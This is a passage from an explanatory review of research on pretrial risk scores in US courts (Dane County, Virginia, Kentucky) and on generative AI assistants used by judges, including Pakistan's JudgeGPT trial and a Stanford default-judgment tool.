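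The full trial makes a large benefit or harm from the PSA unlikely, but it can't exclude a small one. Danser and colleagues' conclusion that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes is therefore slightly too strong. Ben-Michael and colleagues say their 1,891 cases are around 40% of those enrolled, which implies about 4,700 in all. With that many cases, chance alone could move the difference in rearrest rates by two or three percentage points.

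Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA could not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. But this comparison leaves out people who stayed in jail (the selective labels problem), so it could make the score look less informative than it was if the high scorers who got out were the ones with good explanations for their records.

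Their second explanation is that bail makes little difference to how people behave. For example, they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If the printout changed 60 decisions per 1,000 cases, and 5% of those defendants could be deterred, it would have changed the behaviour of about three people. A trial of this size could not detect such a small effect, and even a perfect risk score could prevent very few arrests by improving the choice of bail.

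The choice would still matter. If cash bail prevents few arrests, the case for jailing people who cannot pay it is weaker, and a tool could still help commissioners see whom they can safely release. The trial gives no sign that the PSA helped in this way, since time in jail stayed about the same.

The 2025 PNAS paper came out after these final results but used only the first year's data. It presents its findings as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final analysis. Danser and colleagues' summary covers the full trial but doesn't compare false positives and false negatives, so the evidence on errors still comes from the first year's smaller set of cases.

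Some rearrests are also missing from the data. When Greiner and colleagues wrote their interim report in 2020, they had no records of arrests outside Wisconsin, or of arrests in other Wisconsin counties that had not led to charges. These gaps should affect both groups about equally, so they are more likely to hide a small effect than to create a false one.

The county extended the PSA to all eligible defendants in custody before it had the trial's results. In a memo of 20 December 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, county policy manager Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff would print the PSA for these defendants from 3 January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reported the disappointing findings but still described the PSA as a tool that commissioners may use.

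### Did the trial change how commissioners decided?

In Dane County, the commissioner heard case after case and could learn from each printout of the score, so unlike in most drug trials, treatment in one case could affect the next. Hanson said that as he became familiar with the PSA, he got better at guessing its result when he did not have it. He could not be sure of these guesses, because the staff who prepared the printouts had more information. But if he used them, the score was influencing decisions in both groups, and the trial would underestimate its effect.

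The commissioners had also seen the PSA for about a month before the trial began, so even the first cases without a printout did not show how they would have decided if they had never seen the tool.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) argues that showing a judge the score in only half the cases can itself change how the judge treats it. A judge who wants to handle all defendants consistently may give little weight to a score that is often missing. If the court later provides the score in every case, the judge may rely on it more.

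Suppose a judge who always followed the score would raise the share of people with cash bail by 20 percentage points. When the score conflicts with her own view, she follows it 30% of the time if she sees it in half of her cases, and 50% of the time if she sees it in all of them. The trial would find an increase of 6 points (30% of 20), but showing her the score in every case would raise the share by 10 (50% of 20).

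A trial that showed the score in half the cases could also overestimate the effect of full adoption. A judge may stop responding to high-risk warnings after seeing too many of them, and seeing the score in every case would then weaken its influence. A judge who learns that the tool is often wrong may also trust it less over time.

Imai and colleagues tested whether printouts in earlier cases affected later decisions, and found no significant sign that they did. Raji and Liu point out that this test changes the order of the printouts but not the overall share of cases that have one. If seeing the score half the time affects decisions regardless of the order, the test can't detect the effect.

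Raji and Liu then used the Dane County data to simulate trials with two or three judges. Changing how often each judge saw the score altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but made little difference for white men. The ten-fold figure is uncertain because the data included only 154 non-white women and the original estimate for them was unreliable. More importantly, the simulated judges behaved as Raji and Liu's model assumed, so the simulations show how badly such a trial could mislead but are not evidence that Hanson behaved this way.

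Few trials deal with this problem. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose measuring four effects:

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Global | Always having the tool, against never having it |
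| Immediate | Having it for the first time, against never having it |
| Habituation | Having had it all along, against having it for the first time |
| Skilling | Losing it after regular use, against never having had it |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If a tool at first prevents 20 errors per 1,000 cases, but growing reliance on it later causes 20, its global effect is zero. A court that measured only the global effect might discard the tool, even though training judges to keep checking its advice could have preserved the benefit.

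The Dane County trial can't separate these effects, because the same commissioners kept switching between cases with and without the score. Wang and Baiocchi would instead randomly assign decision-makers to four groups: one that always has the tool, one that never has it, one whose members start using it at different times, and one whose members stop using it at different times. The last group would show whether people who are used to the tool decide better or worse without it.

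This design needs many decision-makers, and in Dane County one commissioner heard most of the cases. If Hanson had always seen the score and Asmus never had, any difference in their decisions might have come from their own habits. Greiner and colleagues have also run three trials in another state that assign the score by defendant instead of by hearing. No defendant then has hearings both with and without the score, but the same judge still handles both kinds of case.

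## What happened when court systems adopted risk scores?

Dane County withheld the score from about half of its hearings, which gave researchers a comparison group. Most court systems that adopt a score give it to every judge at once, so researchers have to compare cases the tool covered with cases it did not, or people whose scores fell just above and just below a cut-off. The most detailed evidence comes from Virginia, which added a score to its sentencing forms in 2002, and Kentucky, which turned a score into official bail advice in 2011. In a brief on both states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued that the effect of such a tool depends heavily on what judges do with it.

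### A tick box in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. *Assessing Risk* recounts that, to offset the cost, the legislature set a target of diverting 25% of non-violent offenders from jail or prison. A new sentencing commission designed a points table to select the people least likely to be convicted of another felony within three years. The table covered drug, larceny and fraud cases in which the sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. It counted age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 points for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison.

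If the total was below the cut-off, the front page of the judge's worksheets had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". That usually meant probation, or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison. Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. They could ignore the tick without explaining why, because it only widened the guidelines and the original jail term still complied.

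Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score but often departed from its recommendations. The working version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), compares people just above and just below the cut-off for a diversion recommendation, who should otherwise be alike. Those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted only 44% of all the people recommended for diversion.

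The cut-off comparison can't show whether the whole scheme reduced imprisonment. For that, Stevenson and Doleac compared cases that qualified for a score with cases that did not, before and after July 2002:

effect = change in qualifying cases − change in other cases

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that influenced all sentencing equally, such as a general turn towards leniency. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the scores. About 30% of the cases that seemed to qualify never received a score, which makes the estimated effect smaller.

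The scheme did not reduce imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) estimates that the share of people sent to jail or prison rose by 1 percentage point, which is well within the margin for chance. Judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a bad sign. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

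Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes another study of Virginia, which analysed over 50,000 convictions and found markedly less jail time for people with low scores. Shorter sentences for this group can leave total jail time unchanged if people with higher scores serve longer, which may explain why this study sounds more favourable.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that jailing people with higher risk scores in place of people with lower scores reduced crime. In one version of their estimate, reconvictions within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, give or take about one point, which is consistent with at most a very small fall.

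A simple calculation suggests that a much larger effect was unlikely. Virginia's score had an AUC of only 0.579, and a machine-learning model with more data reached 0.591. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that jail prevents new felony charges for 13 more people per 100 in the highest-scoring third than in the lowest-scoring third. If the tool led judges to jail 50 more people from the highest third and 50 fewer from the lowest in every 1,000 cases, six or seven fewer people would face new felony charges. That is a fall of under 0.7 percentage points, and the fall in convictions would be smaller.

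Judges also resisted jailing young defendants, who scored high because of their age. After courts adopted the score, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older ones. If judges had followed the score in every case, the increase would have been 15 points. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature and arguably less to blame, so these overrides are not necessarily forecasting mistakes. According to the 2024 article, strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for the young.

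Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial gaps statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase. Among the judges who reacted most strongly to the cut-off, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and partly because judges were more willing to use their discretion to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring Black defendants. The appendix shows that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than those of other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge.

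The score's influence soon faded. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years and in most later periods was too small to distinguish from zero. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years and 35–40% in the years up to 2017. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the score. One judge likened it to consulting a psychic. The effect of the training may have worn off, or judges may have decided that the score gave them little useful information.

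Virginia's separate score for sex offenders had the opposite of its intended effect. It could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges who wanted to be lenient a defence against public anger if a convicted rapist reoffended. Several judges told them this, though the sentencing data can't confirm the motive.

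### Kentucky gives its advice the force of a default

The idea of cover is easier to test in Kentucky, where a pretrial officer phones a judge within 24 hours of an arrest, describes the case, and gets a bail decision in a few minutes. The defendant is not on the call. In early 2011, officers were already using a checklist with a maximum of 24 points and could tell judges whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14 or more).

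On 8 June 2011, a law known as House Bill 463 added a recommendation that judges release people with low or moderate scores without money bail. It did not change the scoring or the handling of high-risk cases. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk". The recommendation was weaker than a true default because nothing happened until the judge decided. But judges had to give a reason only when they disagreed, which made release without money bail the standard answer.

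Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this sequence to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk information. Judges already had access to the risk level before the law, so the law should have changed nothing if a recommendation matters only because it informs them about risk. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones in about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The recommendation raised the share of people released without a money condition by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%.

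That is an increase of about half, from a change that gave judges no new facts about the defendants. It also means judges still required money in roughly half the cases where the law recommended against it.

Albright checked the result at the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. After the law, people just below the cut-off were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. Some of that gap came from the labels "moderate" and "high", and some came from the larger share of people with felony convictions above the cut-off. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 7.6 percentage points for the recommendation itself.

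The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which complicates the comparison. Albright estimates that they had already done so in about 81% of cases. If they had done so in every case, the gap before the law would have been about 7.5 points, which leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation. A larger weakness is that the data cover less than three months before the law, because Kentucky had changed its scoring that March.

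Labels can matter even without a recommendation. Albright cites a 2018 study by the economist Bo Cowgill, who compared people on either side of the cut-offs for COMPAS labels in Broward County, Florida, and found that the label itself affected what happened to them in court.

Why would judges respond to advice that contains no information? Albright's explanation is that it reduces the blame they face when a release goes wrong. In a simplified form of the model, a judge requires money if

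*p* × *b* > *q* × *j*

where *p* is the chance that the person will be rearrested or miss court if released without a money condition, *b* is the blame the judge would then face, *q* is the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, and *j* is the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Suppose *b* is 10, *q* is 50% and *j* is 2. The right-hand side is 1, so the judge requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the legislature's advice halves the blame to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge now releases everyone between 10% and 20%, although the estimate of their risk is the same as before.

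The results fit this model, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that judges complied because they knew from the statute what the legislature wanted. A software company's recommendation would not carry that authority, so the Kentucky results are strong evidence about official advice but weaker evidence about advice in general.

As in Dane County, choosing the cut-off was a policy decision. About 90% of cases scored below 14 points, while judges had been releasing only about a third of people without a money condition. According to Albright, a cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice. With the same scores and a cut-off of 2, the law's recommendations would have been stricter than what judges were already doing.

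### The same advice, different results by race

White defendants in Kentucky benefited more from the recommendation than Black defendants with identical scores. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, because those who handled more Black defendants responded less to the law. This can produce a gap even if no judge treats the two groups differently.

Suppose two counties each have 100 low-risk defendants, and the advice raises release without money by 5 percentage points in one and 25 in the other:

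| | County with the cautious judge | County with the responsive judge | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in release | 5 points | 25 points | |
| Black defendants | 80 | 20 | 9 points |
| White defendants | 20 | 80 | 21 points |

Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports a 2019 finding that judges were more likely to ignore advice to release moderate-risk defendants when the defendants were Black, apparently because they read "moderate" as reassuring for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. Training might correct that habit, but it would do less about the differences between counties. A state could reduce those only by persuading or requiring the reluctant judges to follow the same advice as their colleagues.

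The law affected bail terms more than it affected who left jail. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of Kentucky, published in 2018, found only a small rise in release, which shrank as judges returned to their old habits. Criminal Legal News reports that more than half of the gain had disappeared by 2016, and that later changes in the law gave judges more room to ignore the advice.

Kentucky has since gone further with its Administrative Release programme, which frees some people arrested for minor offences without a judge's decision. Albright (2025) found that the programme raised the rate of release without money bail or a promise to pay by 50 percentage points, more than tripling it. The people and offences differ from those in the 2011 study, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap between the 15-point rise in that study and the 50-point rise under Administrative Release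 gives some idea of how much judges had been limiting release.

### Are judges right to override?

Judges often override risk-score recommendations wherever researchers have counted overrides. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Such figures are evidence that judges use their discretion, but they don't measure how well judges use it.

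Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs that Virginia's judges had spotted risks the score missed. They built a second risk estimate from a wider range of court records and checked whether judges were usually stricter than the official score when the second estimate was higher. They found no such pattern. Youth, sex and unemployment predicted leniency much better. However, both estimates came from official records, so this test could not detect anything a judge had learned only in the courtroom.

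In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested whether the choices of each of 62 bail judges led to less misconduct than the algorithm's would have if it had released the same number of people. They dealt with selective labels as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York City, by using the records of people whom lenient judges had released.

In the 2023 working version, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, about six people, did better than the algorithm.

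The more successful judges seem to have made better use of facts outside the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that Angelova and colleagues collected extra details from case reports, including homelessness, out-of-state addresses, aggravating circumstances and the pretrial officer's recommendation. Adding these details to a model made it better at predicting the successful judges' decisions and worse at predicting those of the others. The successful judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. The less successful judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will get into trouble.

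Some overrides may have nothing to do with the defendant. Albright notes that Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. One would expect this if judges fear blame.

The comparison of what the best judges do differently covers only 62 judges, so it is suggestive at most. It also measures success by misconduct alone, so deliberate leniency towards a teenager would count as a mistake. A rule that lets judges override the scores allows bad overrides as well as good ones, which is a practical difficulty for courts. A court could regularly give each judge figures on how their overrides turned out, but it may take years of cases before one judge's figures mean much.

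### What the pooled studies can show

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review in which Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of risk assessment tools. The odds of incarceration (the chance of being locked up divided by the chance of not being locked up) were 37% lower with a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63. If courts had jailed 50% of people without a tool, that ratio would bring the share down to about 39%. If they had jailed 20%, it would fall to about 14%.

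A drop from 50% to 39% would be large for any justice system, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. The better reason for caution is that Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to have a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. The same caution applies to their finding on reoffending, an odds ratio of 0.85.

Many studies compare a court before and after it adopts a risk score, but courts usually make other changes at the same time. Kentucky passed its law because the number of people behind bars had grown sharply, so officials already wanted more releases. Suppose a county starts using a score in the same month that it hires more pretrial officers and tells judges to avoid cash bail, and the release rate rises from 50% to 65%. In a before-and-after study, the whole increase of 15 percentage points would appear to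 come from the score. If the release rate also rose from 50% to 61% for charges that the score did not cover, the score probably accounts for about 4 of those points.

A comparison group solves this problem only if the tool does not affect that group. In Virginia, people who qualified for a score but got no tick would have been a poor comparison for people who got one, because judges seem to have treated the missing tick as a reason for a longer sentence. A study comparing the two groups would have found a large benefit for people with low scores and missed the harm to everyone else.

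The pooled evidence on race is also thin. Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles in 2024 and found little evidence that the tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but they noted a shortage of high-quality studies. Their finding is compatible with the gaps in Kentucky and in Virginia's most responsive courts, because an average across many places can be close to zero even when the effect in some of them is not.

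### How modest are the effects?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They rely mainly on the null result of the Dane County trial, but also cite the high rate of overrides and Virginia judges' fading interest in the tools. They infer that judges are not becoming too dependent on the tools. That is reasonable for Virginia, but it may not hold for courts that make it harder to depart from the advice.

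Kentucky's law is the hardest case for their verdict, because a rise of half in release without money bail is not modest. The results make more sense when arranged by how much freedom the judge had:

| Arrangement | What a judge had to do to depart from it | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County's printout | Nothing extra | Agreement with the recommendation up 5.6 points |
| Virginia's tick box | Nothing extra | Jail or prison down 6 points for people just below the cut-off |
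| Kentucky's 2011 law | Give the officer a brief reason | Release without money bail up 15 points |
| Kentucky's Administrative Release | No judge decides at the outset | Release without money bail or a promise to pay up 50 points |

The measures and the people differ from row to row, so the table can't prove what caused the pattern. But the pattern fits Albright's finding that advice can change decisions without adding any information. "Modest" fairly describes the effect of giving judges a score and leaving them free to use it, but it poorly describes what happens when a legislature attaches its own policy to the score and asks judges to explain any disagreement.

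Even in Kentucky, where the bail terms that judges set changed a lot, Stevenson's study suggests that releases rose much less. A legislature that wants fewer people in jail could also write a rule that uses no score, such as a ban on money bail for listed minor offences. A score would let it draw the line by risk instead of by charge, but this is worth doing only if the score ranks people well enough to justify treating those on either side of the line differently.

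## What do generative AI assistants change in judges' work?

A generative assistant can search, summarise and draft, so it can affect almost everything a judge reads and writes, whereas a risk score affects one decision at one stage of a case. Many judges have tried a generative assistant, and a large experiment in Pakistan suggests that good training makes them use it far more. The evidence that courts then resolve more cases is weaker, and there is almost no evidence on whether rulings change.

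### Who uses them, and for what?

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, drawn from the 1,738 in the types of court they studied. Of the 112 who replied, about 62% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Northwestern University announced these results under the title *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), though "broad adoption" describes the share who had used AI at all better than the share who used it at least weekly.

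With 112 replies, chance alone could move the 62% by about nine percentage points either way. The missing replies from the other 390 judges create more uncertainty. If only 40% of those judges had used AI, the share for the whole sample would be 45%.

Judges most often used the tools for legal research (30%) and document review (15.5%). Only two of the 110 judges who answered the question about how they used AI drafted documents filed in cases with it, such as orders and opinions. Five used it to inform decisions, and two ticked "make decisions", though it is unclear what they meant. The most common tool was the AI research service in Westlaw, a legal database that judges already knew, followed by ChatGPT.

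These answers may understate use. Fifteen judges who had just reported using particular tools then said that they didn't use AI in their work. Judges also had to answer on behalf of their staff, and some admitted that they didn't know what their clerks did. One described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written. The AI's version cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake.

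Only 39% of the judges said that their court administration had offered AI training, and about a quarter had no official policy on AI for their staff. Other courts are introducing assistants centrally instead of leaving the choice to each judge. A plan announced in June 2026 would give assistants to Crown Court judges in England, and Pakistan's judiciary has already tested one in a national experiment.

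### JudgeGPT

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and about 1.9 million cases were pending in its trial courts in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe how they worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build an assistant called JudgeGPT and test it on 1,559 trial judges, about half the national total.

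JudgeGPT is a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, with a library of 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, the program turns it into search terms and looks for passages containing those words. It adds the ten best matches, totalling about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to the judge's question. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that link to the source passages. Hidden instructions tell it to cite only the cases it has been given.

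All the judges had volunteered for a course. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned them to three groups:

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | When it took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool and check its answers | Spring 2024 (487 judges), autumn 2024 (492), early 2025 (218) |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general | Early 2025 |
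| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general | Early 2025 |

Each course had six evening lectures on Zoom. The targeted course taught judges to use JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and repeatedly warned them about invented citations.

Access alone had little effect on use. Forty weeks after getting the tool, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times each and sent more than 200 prompts. Those with general training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Some of this difference came from five assignments in the targeted course that required AI. But the gap kept widening long after the lectures had ended, so the assignments can't explain all of it.

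In the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, and targeted training raised that share by about 13 percentage points. The experiment therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges who often used other AI tools, such as ChatGPT.

### Did courts resolve more cases?

Mehmood and colleagues' main result is that districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. They estimate that a district where 20% of judges had received targeted training, about the median share, resolved an extra 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

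This estimate doesn't compare the three randomised groups. Pakistan publishes resolved cases by district and year, not by judge, and the latest figures covered 2024, before the control group had even begun its course. Mehmood and colleagues instead calculated the share of each district's judges who were in the spring 2024 wave. They then tested whether districts with a larger share had a larger increase in resolved cases in 2024, relative to 2021–2023. The result was

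extra cases = 9,239 × share of judges trained

which gives 1,848 for a share of 0.2. They added these court records to the study after registering its design.

The main weakness is that the share of a district's judges trained in the first wave depends on how many volunteered as well as on the random draw. Suppose two districts have 20 judges each, and about 31% of volunteers go into the first wave, as in the full sample. If 16 judges volunteer in one district and three in the other, about five judges (25%) will be trained in the first and one (5%) in the second. Almost all of that difference comes from the number of volunteers. A district where most judges sign up for an evening course on technology may also be clearing its backlog in other ways.

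Comparing each district with its own past accounts for lasting differences between districts, but not for new efforts that began in 2024. In that unusual year, trial courts across Pakistan resolved 5.0 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023. The analysis adjusts for the numbers of sitting judges and vacant posts, but the listed adjustments don't include the number of volunteers.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If the fifth of judges who were trained produced the whole 6.3% increase, and they had average caseloads, each would have resolved about 32% more cases (6.3 ÷ 0.2). Yet they sent about five prompts a week. This is possible, since a single prompt can produce a whole draft order, but it would be a remarkably large effect for so little use.

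The paper's summary statistics also appear to contain an error. They list the share of trained judges as averaging 1.68 and reaching 48, although a share can't exceed 1. The table may just be mislabelled, but if those values went into the analysis, a few extreme districts could account for much of the result.

Some checks support the estimate. Districts with larger and smaller shares had similar caseloads and staffing beforehand, and the result holds when any one region is left out. An alternative version that uses the logarithm of the number of trained judges and adjusts for court size also gives a positive estimate, but a much less certain one. Overall, the 6.3% is a reason to collect better data and shouldn't be treated as the measured effect of the tool. The same goes for the paper's estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent, which is calculated from the extra cases.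 Counts of resolved cases for each judge would remove most of this uncertainty, because the experiment randomised judges.

### Appeals, writing and who wins

A court can resolve cases faster by deciding them badly. Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs of this in appeals to other judges within the district courts. At the median share of trained judges, they estimated that appeals fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of 19. Like the caseload estimate, this one comes from comparing districts, so it has the same weakness. It is too early to know how many rulings higher courts will reverse, and some litigants who lose unfairly can't afford to appeal.

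They also collected about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted during the courses. Detection software classified more text as AI-generated when judges had access to JudgeGPT. With targeted training, the estimated increase was 8.5 percentage points, from 15% in the control group. The length and readability of the opinions did not clearly change.

A language model assessed quality by comparing opinions that the same judge had written before and after the course. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 pairs and agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. But the difference between the groups is only borderline significant, the 259 judges chose which opinions to submit, and a well-written opinion can still reach the wrong result.

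The study's outcome measures include resolved cases, appeals and the wording of opinions, but not which side won. It found no clear change in biased language about women or religion, but JudgeGPT could have made courts more favourable to landlords, prosecutors or husbands without affecting that language or the other measures. It could equally have had no effect on who wins.

### Handing over the substance

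In the chat logs, more than half of the judges' prompts were requests for information, such as an explanation of a legal rule. In about another fifth, the judge had already decided what the text should say and wanted help writing or editing it.

In about one prompt in five, judges handed over substantive work by asking JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance. One judge asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. Another described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

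One in five would mean about 40 such requests from a judge who sent 200 prompts. Some may have been coursework, and the logs don't show whether the judge followed the answer. A judge might also have wanted to test a decision already reached. Still, this differs greatly from the American survey, where hardly anyone admitted to using AI for decisions. The two groups work in very different courts, but the logs contain what judges actually typed and so, unlike the survey, don't depend on what they were willing to report.

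Compared with the general course alone, targeted training led judges to request more summaries and text improvements and to ask the tool fewer open-ended legal questions. Mehmood and colleagues consider this safer, because a judge can check an edited paragraph against the original more easily than a general statement of law. That is true of grammar edits but less so of summaries, because omissions are hard to spot.

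### A task with answers that can be checked

A more limited assistant, built at Stanford University, reviews requests for default judgments, which a court can grant when the person being sued doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases, so a faulty claim will often go unnoticed unless the court catches it. Court lawyers spend about four minutes on each request.

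In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students first checked 188 debt cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. They also found that 10% should have led to a smaller award, and that 32% contained errors the creditor should have corrected before judgment.

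The Default Assistant checks seven legal requirements. For each, it retrieves the relevant pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picks out quotations and tables. The program discards any it can't find in the original file. The model then marks the requirement as satisfied or not and explains why, with links to the highlighted passages.

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 other law students, trained them for 80 minutes, and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Average accuracy per requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and reviewing took 26% less time. The gains varied widely:

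| Requirement | Correct without the tool | Correct with it | Fewer errors | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supports the balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Evidence supports the last payment date, and the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| The request stays within the original claim | 90% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

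The tool helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact, because checking a quoted date takes less time than finding it. Errors fell by 62%, from about 14 wrong answers per 100 to about five.

Most of the improvement came from students wrongly flagging fewer valid claims, which mainly helps creditors. The evidence that the tool protects defendants is weaker. In 11 reviews of cases with a defect that should have blocked judgment, students without the tool caught eight and students with it caught nine. The gain was larger for inflated claims, where the number caught rose from 11 to 17 out of 18. Students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

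The answer key is also imperfect, since it came from a majority vote of law students, who sometimes disagreed. But unlike the Pakistan study, this experiment could measure whether people with an assistant gave more correct answers, because a payment date is either in the file or not. We can learn little from the results about tasks where the judge must decide whom to believe.

### Highlights and summaries

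Different outputs from the same model can have very different effects. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 US law students to read three complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answer questions about them. The students worked in early 2022, before ChatGPT, with a commercial tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters that could summarise a complaint in one sentence and shade the words that had most influenced the summary.

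| Help given | Effect on time | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 30% faster (under 16 minutes instead of 22) | None found |
| Summary | No gain | None found |
| Both | Faster than no help, but slower than highlighting alone | None found |

Highlighting may have worked better because it leaves the original text in front of the reader, though the experiment didn't test this. Modern tools write longer and better summaries, so the finding that summaries save no time may be out of date. Worledge and colleagues describe a later experiment in which access to GPT-4 made 59 law students much faster at drafting, with little or no change in quality.

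Law students are an imperfect stand-in for judges in all these experiments. Court staff may have reviewed hundreds of similar files and know where to look, so a tool could be less useful to them than to students, who are new to the work. But students in the Stanford study had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. They were stricter than the real court, which had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although six had serious defects. A tool might therefore help rushed staff more than it helped students.

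Students also have no backlog and don't answer to anyone for the result. They used each tool once, so they had no time to grow careless or to learn its weaknesses. They may also decide cases differently from judges. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran later repeated with GPT-4o, law students followed precedent where judges were swayed by sympathy. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court, which should show how the court's own staff respond.

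### How can a summary steer a ruling?

A summary can influence a judge without recommending anything, because it determines which facts the judge sees first and how they are connected. Suppose a landlord sues a tenant for £3,000 in unpaid rent. Here are two summaries of the same file:

- The tenant stopped paying rent in January and owes £3,000. The tenant says that the boiler was faulty.
- The boiler failed in December. The landlord did not answer three emails about it, and the tenant has withheld £3,000 in rent since January.

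A judge who checked every sentence of either summary against the file would find no mistake. But the first summary makes the boiler sound like an excuse, and the second makes the unpaid rent sound like a response to neglect. Reading the whole file would correct the impression only if the judge read it with an open mind, and a judge who has already seen the first summary may read the emails as background to a case about debt.

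A search tool can influence a ruling through the precedents it retrieves. JudgeGPT ranks passages by matching words, so a relevant judgment that uses different terms may not be among the ten passages it retrieves. If that judgment supports the opposite ruling, the judge would get a fluent answer with genuine citations that doesn't mention it.

An AI assistant's draft of the facts can settle a disputed point even if the judge leaves the result blank, because the draft has to describe what happened. For example, it might include the sentence "the tenant did not report the fault until February" when the parties disagree about the date. Changing that sentence later may mean rewriting the reasons that depend on it, and a busy judge has less reason to do so if the draft already reads well.

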